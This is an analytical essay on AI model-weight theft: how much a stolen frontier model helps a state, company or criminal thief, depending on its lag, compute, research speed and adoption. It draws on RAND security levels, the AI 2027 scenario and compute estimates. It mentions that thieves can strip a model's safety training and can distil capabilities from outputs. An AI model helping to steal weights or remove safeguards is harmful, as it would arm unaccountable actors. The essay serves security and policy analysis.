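# What a stolen AI model changes when one project leads and when many do

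## What does a model thief take, and what makes an AI world concentrated or diffused?

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most valuable thing to steal is the file of model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's help or permission.

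How much a theft changes depends on what the thief had before. In a concentrated world, one project is far ahead of every other. If one company has a model two years ahead of all others and a foreign government copies the file, the government closes a two-year gap in model capability. In a diffused world, several independent actors have models at or near the frontier (the capability of the best models that exist at a given time, released or not). If five companies have nearly equal models and the government's own model is three months behind, copying one of theirs closes only a three-month gap. The smaller gain in the second case depends on the government already being close behind, and we can't tell from the number of leading companies whether a thief is that close.

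### Weights, secrets and access

A computer running a language model converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of weights in a fixed order, and converts the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. This takes a great deal of computing power, data and technique, and the finished weights contain the result. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation whose study of weight security is often cited in the field, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing such a model from scratch would need comparable computers, data and methods, but a thief who copies the weights does not have to train the model at all.

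According to RAND, the thief still needs two things. One is the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The other is inference compute, the computing power for running the finished model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). That is cheap for one user, but running thousands of copies day and night takes far more compute, which may be the real limit for some thieves.

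Copying the file costs almost nothing. RAND estimated that frontier models take up terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold. The victim keeps its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it cannot regain control of the stolen copy, because the thief can duplicate it, move it to offline machines, or publish it. RAND knew of one leak, or two by a looser count, that put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its developer's control. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on protecting AI laboratories from states, pointed out that the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer put in before release. A model that refused to help with a weapon may then help. The thief does not get the next version, though, so unless it has the skill and the computers to train the model further, its copy stays as it was on the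 day of the theft while the victim's models improve.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished know-how about building and training models. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) compared a damaging leak of these secrets, which might be one kilobyte of text, with two terabytes of weights. Dean described the difference as about a millionfold, but those figures give about two billionfold. An engineer can memorize a kilobyte of text, and Dean estimated that around a thousand employees had fairly broad access to such insights. Dean and Thiergart both conclude that secrets are much harder to protect than weights.

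Training secrets are also harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief has to train a model with them, which takes data centres and months. But the secrets can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the thief one model immediately. A state with large data centres might well prefer the secrets, while a criminal group with a few rented servers could do almost nothing with them.

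Someone who buys or abuses access to a model takes neither. The customer sends requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can watch the traffic, block a request or close the account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company disrupted the activity in each one. This control can lapse, as Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could repair that fault because the model was still on its own systems, but a developer can't restore the filters on a copy running on a thief's machines.

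A developer with access to a model can copy some of its ability without taking the weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, according to American security agencies, China-based companies do this to American frontier models.

### Lag, counterfactual gain and decisive strategic advantage

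An actor's lag is how many months its best available model is behind the frontier. If it is December and the best model a government can use matches what the leader had in June, the government's lag is six months.

The counterfactual gain from a theft is what the thief can do with the stolen model beyond what it could have done without it. A hacker who steals a model that writes working attack code gains a great deal if no other model available to the hacker can write such code, and little if a free one can. Measured in months, a first estimate is a subtraction:

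counterfactual gain = thief's lag before the theft − lag of the stolen model

The time a thief gains is how far it is behind the frontier minus how far its victim is behind (or zero, if the result is negative). A thief 18 months behind gains 18 months by stealing a frontier model, or 16 by stealing from a company two months behind. A thief three months behind gains only one month from that company, and might reasonably decide that the theft isn't worth the effort.

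Months are a rough measure of a model's lead, because models improve faster at some tasks than at others. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic heavily uses an internal model it calls Model 2 and has no current plan to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) compared it with Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, or about one month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. So a thief that already had something like Mythos 5 and wanted a better general assistant would gain about a month by stealing Model 2. One that wanted to speed up its own AI research might gain considerably more. Mowshowitz suspects the one-month figure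 is too low, since Anthropic may not have given a model for internal work the full range of general skills.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all others. A state would have one if its AI could disable every rival's weapons before the rivals could respond. Selling more coding assistants than its competitors would not give a company such an advantage. A project can therefore be the lone leader without having a decisive strategic advantage, and a thief who catches up with it does not necessarily gain one.

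### Three things that "diffused" can mean

People who call AI diffused may mean that many projects hold a frontier model, that the thief already has a good alternative to the stolen model, or that anyone can download a good model. The thief's best alternative is at least as good as the best model it can download, because even a group that has never trained a model can run an open-weight one, whose weights the developer has published. A thief may also have better options, such as its own model or paid access to someone else's. Paid access is less dependable, because a government or a developer can withdraw it. For example, the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Johnson (2026) noted in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, an account of the company's stock-market filing.

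The three facts often occur together but don't have to. The figures in the table are invented for a case in which the thief steals a model exactly at the frontier and has no paid access to a frontier model.

| Setting | Projects at the frontier | Best model anyone can download | Thief's own best model | Counterfactual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone leader; a rival state steals | 1 | None | 24 months behind | 24 months |
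| One leader, with a close follower that publishes its weights; a criminal group steals | 1 | 4 months behind | None | 4 months |
| Five closed laboratories; one steals from another | 5 | None | 1 month behind | 1 month |
| Five closed laboratories; an outsider steals | 5 | None | None | Everything the model can do |

Both rows with five laboratories describe the same industry. It is as diffused as it could be by number of projects, and a theft hardly matters to the laboratories themselves. But the theft takes the outsider from having nothing to having a frontier model, because all five laboratories keep their weights private. A criminal group in the second row gains much less, although only one project is at the frontier there. The size of the thief's gain therefore depends on its best alternative, and the number of projects affects that gain only so far as it improves the alternative. The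 number may still matter for other reasons, since having five laboratories gives thieves more places to steal from but also means more parties can respond.

### The thieves and the defences

A rival state steals to close a military or economic gap. It may have the laboratories and data centres to use a stolen model on a large scale, but it may also have a good model already. A rival company wants better products or a shortcut in research, and may be only weeks behind its victim. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing names competitors as well as state-backed actors among those who might pressure its staff. A criminal or terrorist group wants money or destruction. It is unlikely to have trained its own model, so without theft it usually has only the models it can download or use without getting caught.

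RAND grades a developer's security on five levels, by the strongest attacker it could withstand. In Dean's table of these levels, levels 1 and 2 stop amateurs and individual professional hackers, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees with budgets of up to $1 million. Level 4 stops routine operations by intelligence agencies. Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion and teams of about a thousand people.

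In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and working towards level 3. They do not seem to have moved far since. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, which cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August risk report, which put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques outside the scope of its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

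If those ratings are about right, a criminal group will probably fail to get past the defences, but a determined state may well succeed. States are also the thieves most likely to have a decent model already, so they have less to gain from stealing one. But their gain is increased by the fact that they are the most likely to have the computers to exploit it.

### Where the world stands in December 2026

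The world of December 2026 is somewhere between concentrated and diffused, and exactly where depends on how one defines "diffused". By the number of projects, it is fairly diffused. More than one company works at the frontier, and they compete closely. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told Johnson that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable releases had led OpenAI to reorganise its whole strategy around matching them.

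For a state with strong laboratories, the gap is probably months. Dean's April 2025 forecast assumed, as part of a scenario, that China would stay about six months behind the best internal American models until early 2027. Internal models complicate any such figure, because an actor that looks three months behind the best public model may be further behind the best internal one. A thief who takes the internal model closes that larger gap. Internal models in August 2026 included Anthropic's Model 2 and OpenAI's Astra. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

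Downloads are the hardest of the three to classify. Chinese open-weight models are widely used around the world, so every criminal group has at least the capabilities they provide. In October 2026 Yoon judged that these models were not powerful enough to chain together complex exploits or develop new viruses. If so, the abilities that such a group would most want to steal were still concentrated. But published models keep improving, and such a judgement can go out of date within months.

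The press coverage up to 5 December 2026 reports no theft of a leading laboratory's current weights. Constantin's account of espionage against technology companies mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes Anthropic's statement that people using false identities have applied for its jobs. Johnson reports that Anthropic expects foreign governments and other attackers to try harder to reach its models as the models get better at hacking, and that it has gone ahead with projects despite known gaps in its defences. These reports are evidence of attempted spying and weak defences. The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that had a copy would have good reason to keep quiet.

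## Would stealing a lone leader's model flip the balance of power?

A thief who stole a lone leader's model could close most of the gap within weeks or months. The theft alone can't put the thief ahead, because a copied model is no better than the original. The balance of power could flip or only become more even, depending on how fast each side moves afterwards and how much the lead mattered to begin with.

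### The argument for a flip

The argument starts from the claim that a lone project's advantage is its lead. Suppose an American company has a model that can find serious flaws in military software, and every other model is at least 18 months behind. American agencies can use the model to break into a rival's networks and repair their own, while the rival can do neither. If the rival copies the weights, it can search American software for the same kinds of flaws and repair its own. Once the copy is running, the rival has closed most of a gap that would otherwise have taken it at least 18 months to close.

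The theft may also speed up the rival's later research, because a model that writes software and runs experiments can help build its successor. A project's AI research multiplier is how many times faster its AI research goes with its AI's help than without it. A laboratory with a multiplier of 3 does three months of unaided research every month. If the leader has a multiplier of 3 and a rival of the same size has no useful AI, the rival does a third as much research and keeps falling further behind. Stealing the model nearly closes the gap and gives the rival the same multiplier, so for the moment it stops falling behind.

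This second gain is unusual. A spy who steals a jet engine design gets a better engine, but the spy's country still has to design the next one at its old speed. The argument is right that a thief may gain in both ways, but it does not establish that the thief ends up ahead, which is what "flip" suggests.

### A shorter lead, parity or reversal

Subtracting one lag from the other leaves out the time that the thief needs to move the model, find computers for it and get it working. Counting that delay,

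months gained = thief's lag before the theft − age of the copy when the thief has it running

A thief 18 months behind the victim gains 16 months if the stolen copy is two months old by the time it runs. If the same thief needs eight months to get the copy running, it gains only 10. The copy's age is counted from when the model was the victim's best, so stealing last year's model reduces the gain by a year.

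The age of the copy can't be less than zero, so the most that the file can do is bring the thief level. What happens next depends on pace. If the victim's research goes at a steady speed, then

thief's lag after t months = age of the copy when it first runs + (1 − r) × t

Here t is the number of months since the copy started running, and r is the thief's research speed divided by the victim's. The table shows the results for the thief who was 18 months behind and whose copy is two months old when it first runs.

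| Outcome | Thief's research speed | Position when the copy first runs | Position a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lead | Half the victim's | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
| Near-parity | Equal to the victim's | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
| Reversal | 1.25 times the victim's | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |

A single theft has a temporary effect if the thief can't keep up afterwards. A thief working at half the victim's speed would be 18 months behind again after 32 months. The theft would still have helped, since the thief would presumably have worked more slowly without the stolen model and been further behind by then.

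To reverse the balance of power, the thief therefore needs some advantage besides the stolen model. More computing power would be enough, because the thief could run more copies of the model and more experiments with them. Fewer safety delays might also be enough. A thief with a copy of OpenAI's Astra would not share OpenAI's reasons for slowing its release, and could use it for hacking at once. A thief could also put the model to military use faster than the victim's own government does. The thief might then be stronger in a conflict even if its best model was still slightly worse.

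A victim that does not know about the theft is at a further disadvantage. Its government may plan operations around software flaws it believes only its own model can find, even though the thief has already found and repaired them. It also has no reason to tighten its security, so the thief can come back for the next model. But the victim usually still has the staff and computers that built the model, which limits how long the thief can keep up.

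### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) works through such a theft month by month. The scenario draws on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still a story, and its numbers are the writers' judgements. They are useful for checking how the argument for a flip turns out once the details are filled in, but they are not evidence of how a real theft would go.

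The leader in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its competitors are 3 to 9 months behind, so it does not have a pure monopoly. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. By the arithmetic above, a theft could gain China six months at most, far less than the 16 months in the earlier example.

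In AI 2027, stealing OpenBrain's model is attractive mainly because it would speed up China's own AI research. The company's first important model, Agent-1, makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (improvement in methods, as distinct from growth in computing power) 50% faster. AI 2027 estimates that stealing it could make China's research nearly 50% faster. China's leaders think they can probably succeed only once, since OpenBrain will notice and improve its security, so they have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may no longer be able to reach. They decide to wait. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and China steals it in February.

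OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House. (In the accompanying security forecast, Dean allowed up to a month for the government to find out.) The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because by then China has 40% of its AI computing power at a hardened site cut off from outside networks. Dean expected the theft to push OpenBrain to level 4 on RAND's security scale. Getting from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority.

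The authors considered having China steal a later model as well, but thought it was a toss-up. They settled on one theft mainly because they thought the company and the government together could quickly make another attempt much harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so a second theft would have gained it too little to justify the greater effort.

By August 2027 DeepCent has deployed the stolen Agent-2 and trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain and works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. China has 10% of the world's total, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. AI speeds up DeepCent's research by a factor of 10 and OpenBrain's by a factor of 25. China has also lost its last spy in OpenBrain and will have to train its own models from then on. *AI 2027* expects the gap to widen, if anything. *Introducing AI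 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors, says China maintains "near-parity".

In *AI 2027*, a capable state, China, steals the leader's best model and still does not take the lead. The theft does change the order of the followers. In July 2027 the other American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain, the leader, had in January. Judging by these releases, they are about six months behind. China was at least that far behind a year earlier and is now two months behind.

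"Two months behind" also makes the gap sound smaller than it is. OpenBrain's algorithmic research multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so the two months between the rivals contain at least 20 months of ordinary research. In mid-2026, China was six months behind a company with a multiplier of about 1.5, which is nine months of ordinary research. Although China's lag has fallen by two thirds in calendar time, the research gap has more than doubled because OpenBrain keeps accelerating. If a leader's speed doubles every two months, a follower who stays two months behind always works at half the leader's speed.

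If the danger is a surprise attack with a new capability, the two-month lead may matter most, since China has to wait that long before it can do the same. If the two sides fight with what they have today, the gap in capability matters more. Both endings of the scenario include the theft, so they don't show how far behind China would have been without it.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared their scenario with events and estimated in August that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They still thought 12% was a reasonable figure for China's share of computing power and that a lag of about six months was basically right. One index of general capability put the lag at four months, but they suspected this was too low because it would mean China already had a model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they did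 not think it had one.

Other parts of the scenario have not come true. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a single national effort from mid-2026, but this does not seem to have happened. That matters for the theft because the merged project is the one that uses the stolen model. The three authors thought the leading American companies had not reached security level 3 either, although they acknowledged that protection of the weights alone might be better.

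They also lowered their estimates of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. Kokotajlo's median estimate for August 2026 was that AI doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies. Coding is only one part of AI research, so the speed-up for research as a whole would be lower. A thief at that time would therefore have gained less speed than the thief of Agent-2 does in the story. But Kokotajlo expected the gain (the speed-up minus one) to double about every five months, which would take the speed-up from 2 to 5 in ten months. If that is about right, a thief who can steal only once has good reason to wait, as China does in the scenario.

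These forecasts have shifted considerably. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timeline work, found that three of the scenario's authors pushed back their dates for a superhuman AI programmer during 2025, and that two of them moved the dates forward again in early 2026. The revisions barely change the estimate of China's lag, but they make the size of the speed-up from theft, and the date when it becomes large, much less certain.

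### Who gains when one actor leads

*AI 2027* follows a single path, while the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) compares eight possible futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. The futures are sorted by whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by whether the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose it, or development stops. Pavel and colleagues tested and revised the scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for their large effects and did not try to pick the most likely ones.

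Pavel and colleagues think the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most important factor in who gains. A lone leader can collect most of the benefit, which also makes its model so valuable to a thief. In the scenario "The New '90s", American companies develop AGI in close partnership with their government. Everyone else is more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in putting it to use. Pavel and colleagues list export controls on chips and strict security that prevents theft from American laboratories among the possible reasons for this lead.

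If that security failed, a state that stole the model could close the gap of a year or more in creating AGI. It would still be years behind in applications, because it would lack the factories that the Americans had already rebuilt around the model and their years of experience in using it. The result might come to resemble another of the scenarios, "Cold War 2", in which the United States and China have roughly equal AGI and neither has a clear economic or military edge. That would be a large loss for the United States, but it would not make China dominant.

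China comes out on top in "Authoritarian Advantage" because it leads in commercialising AGI and building it into society, not because of theft. It also sells surveillance technology and infrastructure abroad, while the United States struggles with unemployment and unrest. This fits the earlier point that a state overtakes the leader by using its models better.

In "The Wild Frontier", many states, companies and other groups end up with powerful AI, and both the United States and its adversaries lose power. Models spread there through stolen weights, through developers publishing them, and because AGI turns out to be cheap to build. A theft from a lone leader could start such a process if the thief passed the model on or failed to protect it. Many groups would then hold the model instead of one leader, and the original thief would also lose its advantage.

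These scenarios are thought experiments that rest heavily on assumptions, as Pavel and colleagues acknowledged. The argument for a flip assumes that technical leadership in AI brings a geopolitical advantage. They were unsure that it brings any, since a fast follower might get the same benefits, though one without enough computing power might be unable to catch up.

### Would the lone lead have been decisive?

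Stealing the leader's model can take away only the advantage that the lead would have given. If an 18-month lead in AI would have let one state dominate all others, a rival that steals the model may save itself from domination. If the lead would have brought only some profitable software and a somewhat better air force, the theft is an ordinary, though expensive, case of espionage.

The case for a decisive lead rests on an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research builds better AI, which speeds up the research further. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could make the first project to build AGI a world government in practice. The project would control its AI systems, which would soon far exceed human ability. It might then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a comparable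 system. How likely this is depends on how fast progress becomes, how long that pace lasts, and how far the project can manage without chips or other help from outsiders.

Forethought, a research organisation, published this note as work in progress and called the power of such a system speculative. The note also lists a much less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope. Even in the dramatic version, a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in charge, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A lone lead is also hard to keep because other countries can see what it would lead to, and they might get the weights without stealing them, by threatening war or withholding parts the leader needs to make chips.

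If the explosion does happen and is fast, the timing of a theft matters more than how many months the thief gains. A rival that copies the model just before the explosion begins could go through its own explosion, which might leave neither side far enough ahead to dominate. A rival that copies it six months later might find that the leader had already acted on its lead. To dominate, the thief would have to get through the explosion faster than the victim, which again depends on the thief's research speed.

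RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* presents an opposing view, in which the United States and China are in a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to a single AGI. If so, a stolen model is worth only as much as the thief's companies, armed forces and public services can do with it. Most of the victim's advantage would come from years of adoption, which the thief could not steal along with the model.

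Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tried to work out when an early lead fades and when it grows. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks how good each one's AI is, how widely each uses it, and how much hardware each has to run it. The gap in income per person depends on technology, deployment and capital. Written as ratios of the leader to the follower, Sytsma's formula is

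income ratio = (capital ratio)^α × (technology ratio × deployment ratio)^(1 − α)

where α is capital's share of output. To take an invented example, let α be one third, and let the leader have three times as much capital per person, AI that makes labour four times as productive, and twice as much deployment. The leader's income per person is then about 5.8 times the follower's. If the follower steals the model and the technology ratio falls to 1, the leader's income is still about 2.3 times as high. The theft has removed well over half of the gap, and what remains is the part due to factories, data centres and adoption.

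Sytsma's simulations bear on whether there would be a decisive lead to steal, though they did not include a theft. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports the results of 4,000 combinations of assumptions. Between 40% and 60% of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusts, ended with the leader's income at 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. In 96% of those runs, better AI sped up further AI progress. The median time to reach the 100-fold gap with this feedback was about 10 years, and the quickest runs took about three.

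Those percentages describe results across a wide range of assumptions, in a model where AI can replace all human labour, alliances do not exist, and the outcome measured is income, not military power. They are not probabilities that a real lead would become decisive. Still, they make it hard to dismiss the idea that a lead could reinforce itself. They also suggest that this might take years, which gives a follower several chances to respond and makes any one theft less likely to decide the outcome. States may act on a belief in a decisive lead before anyone knows whether it is true. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) identifies the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a driver of the race.

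Sytsma also used the simulations to test measures that a follower might take to slow the leader down. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, because the feedback had less of a gap to act on. The same may be true of theft. An early thief would get a weaker model, but would interrupt the growth of the lead while it was still small. A thief who waits for a better model, as China does in *AI 2027*, lets the leader build up more data centres and experience. In 82 of the 4,000 runs, this kind of accumulation alone made the leader permanently dominant. The leader did this mostly by reinvesting its AI income in hardware, which it would still have after a theft.

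## How much can a thief do without the victim's computers and know-how?

Stolen weights give a thief one working model. The thief still needs chips to run many copies of it and its own methods for building the next one. Its companies, laboratories or armed forces also have to learn how to use the model, and those on the victim's side usually have a head start.

### What still separates thief and victim after a theft

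In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that persuaded some people that China had nearly caught up with the United States. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025) that this changed little. Greenblatt's reasoning was that if AI becomes transformative soon, American companies won't have secured their models by then, and China will probably steal them however good its own are. Greenblatt expected the United States to do the same to DeepSeek if DeepSeek led and kept its weights private.

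When AI first speeds up the labour in AI research tenfold, Greenblatt expects companies to be at RAND's security level 3 or below, so a state that wants the model can easily steal it. By the time AI outperforms the top human experts, Greenblatt thinks security may have reached level 4, but that the model probably still gets stolen. Greenblatt expects the defences to hold only for AI far beyond human ability, partly because AI will have helped to build them. In this forecast, both sides therefore end up with models that can replace human experts. They still differ in how much compute they have, how long they need to adapt to the model, and how well they use it.

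Greenblatt ranks compute first because the AI can shorten the other two delays. For instance, a stolen model can help write the software that serves it to users, but it cannot supply a data centre. Greenblatt therefore thinks that export controls would have to cover the chips used for inference as well as those used for training. A rule that only tries to prevent large training runs, for example by limiting the speed of a chip's memory, does little against a thief who has skipped the training.

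The conclusion about chips seems right if the thefts happen. The ranking is less certain, since it assumes that organisations will let the AI speed up their adaptation, and many are slow to change even when they have good advice. A competitive industry also helps with adaptation. Greenblatt acknowledged that DeepSeek's success made it likely that China could use stolen models sooner.

### The same model on a fifth of the chips

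Suppose a thief and its victim hold the same model, and each chip runs one copy. If, for illustration, the victim has a million chips and the thief has 200,000, the victim can run five times as many copies as the thief.

If research output is proportional to compute, a thief with 20% of the victim's compute does 20% as much research. But returns may diminish, because copies of the model duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If output grows with the square root of compute, the thief does about 45% as much research as the victim (√0.2 ≈ 0.45).

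The thief also has the advantage of having no customers to serve. If the victim uses half its chips to serve the public and the thief uses all of its chips for research, the ratio of the thief's research compute to the victim's is twice the ratio of their total compute.

| How the two sides use their chips | Victim's research copies | Thief's research copies | Thief's output if proportional | Thief's output if it follows the square root |
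|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use every chip for research | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 45% |
| The victim gives half its chips to customers | 500,000 | 200,000 | 40% | 63% |

We can put these speeds into the earlier formula for the thief's lag. If the copy is two months old when it first runs, the thief is between 6 and 12 months behind a year later, depending on the row and column. It falls further behind in every case, even though it has the same model the victim had.

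Which column is closer to the truth may depend on who does the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If human researchers still do most of the work, and both sides have the same number of them, the thief is short only of compute for experiments. It progresses at 0.2^0.45, or about 48%, of the victim's rate, which is close to the square-root case. If copies of the model do nearly all the work, the thief has a fifth of the victim's labour and compute. The exponents on labour and compute add up to one, so its progress falls to 20% of the victim's. A shortage of chips would therefore hurt the thief most when AI has taken over the research, which is also when the stolen model is most valuable.

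Tadepalli applied the formula to an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli objected that a company has good reason to buy more compute for researchers who become more productive. After allowing for that, Tadepalli attributed less than half of the speed-up to AI. If that is right, a thief who copied Anthropic's model and added no chips would get less than half of Anthropic's speed-up.

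### Who has the chips

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the leading developers used for research, training and inference combined in December 2025. The estimates are in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
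| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, though the evidence on them is patchier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China's big technology companies can spend more than these two, but still less than their American counterparts. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

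The newest figures concern hardware that China makes for itself. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it had roughly 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and expected it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is slower. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, combined these two gaps and expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

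Chinese companies have access to somewhat more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also buy foreign chips, rent them through cloud services and smuggle them. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese compute leave out smuggled chips.

So the hypothetical thief with a fifth of the victim's chips is much better off than MiniMax or Zhipu would be if either stole a model from OpenAI. A government that pooled the whole country's chips would have more than a fifth. In *AI 2027*, China has half as much compute as OpenBrain when it runs the stolen model. But pooling takes time. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), proposes measuring the delay between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and having the capacity available. A state that needs a year to gather its chips is in a weaker position in a crisis than its total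 suggests.

The victim's government could pool chips too. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A thief must also keep buying chips to avoid falling further behind. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute during 2025. A thief that began that year with a fifth of OpenAI's compute and added none would have ended it with about a twentieth.

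### Can skill make up for fewer chips?

Chinese laboratories have stayed closer to the frontier than their compute would suggest. In September 2026, Osmonbekov reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that they were catching up with American companies by being more efficient. American agencies attributed this to training on the outputs of American models, but analysts told Osmonbekov there were other explanations.

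Epoch AI had asked in April whether such efficiency could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A company short of chips can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. These close the gap only if they help the poorer company more than the richer one. Invention probably doesn't, because companies need compute to test ideas, and the rich ones can also pay for the best researchers. Copying helps somewhat. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. But the rich companies read their rivals' papers too. Training on a better model's outputs looked most useful. It might cut the compute needed several-fold, though the evidence was thin and the size of the cut depended heavily on the tests used.

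Epoch AI tentatively concluded that all this together probably falls short of a factor of ten. Stealing weights passes Epoch AI's test in one respect, since it helps the thief and not the victim, but it helps only once. Afterwards both sides have the same model, and the side with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies on the next research problem.

### When running the model costs more than training it

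In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that getting a model's weights for free may be worth less than it seems. A developer can improve a model's answers by giving it more compute for each one, so that it works through a problem at length before answering. Suppose that training runs stop growing at about the level of GPT-5, and that further gains come from using a hundred times as much compute per task. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for the compute used on every task.

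Let T be the cost of developing a model and R the cost of running it over its useful life. The theft then saves

share of total cost saved = T / (T + R)

If the two costs are equal, the thief saves half. If R grows a hundredfold while T stays the same, it saves about 1%. The number of copies also falls by a factor of 100, so a victim who could have run a million copies can run only 10,000, and a thief with a fifth of the chips can run 2,000. (Ord made an exception for small-scale misuse, where a thief needs only a few good answers and the running cost hardly matters.)

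By 2025, OpenAI was splitting its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, research and development had taken the larger part. By Ord's reasoning, a thief who wanted to serve as many people as OpenAI would still have had to pay at least half of the total cost, which is substantial but far below 99%. Much of OpenAI's inference bill also came from having around a billion users, which is different from needing a hundred times the compute for each task.

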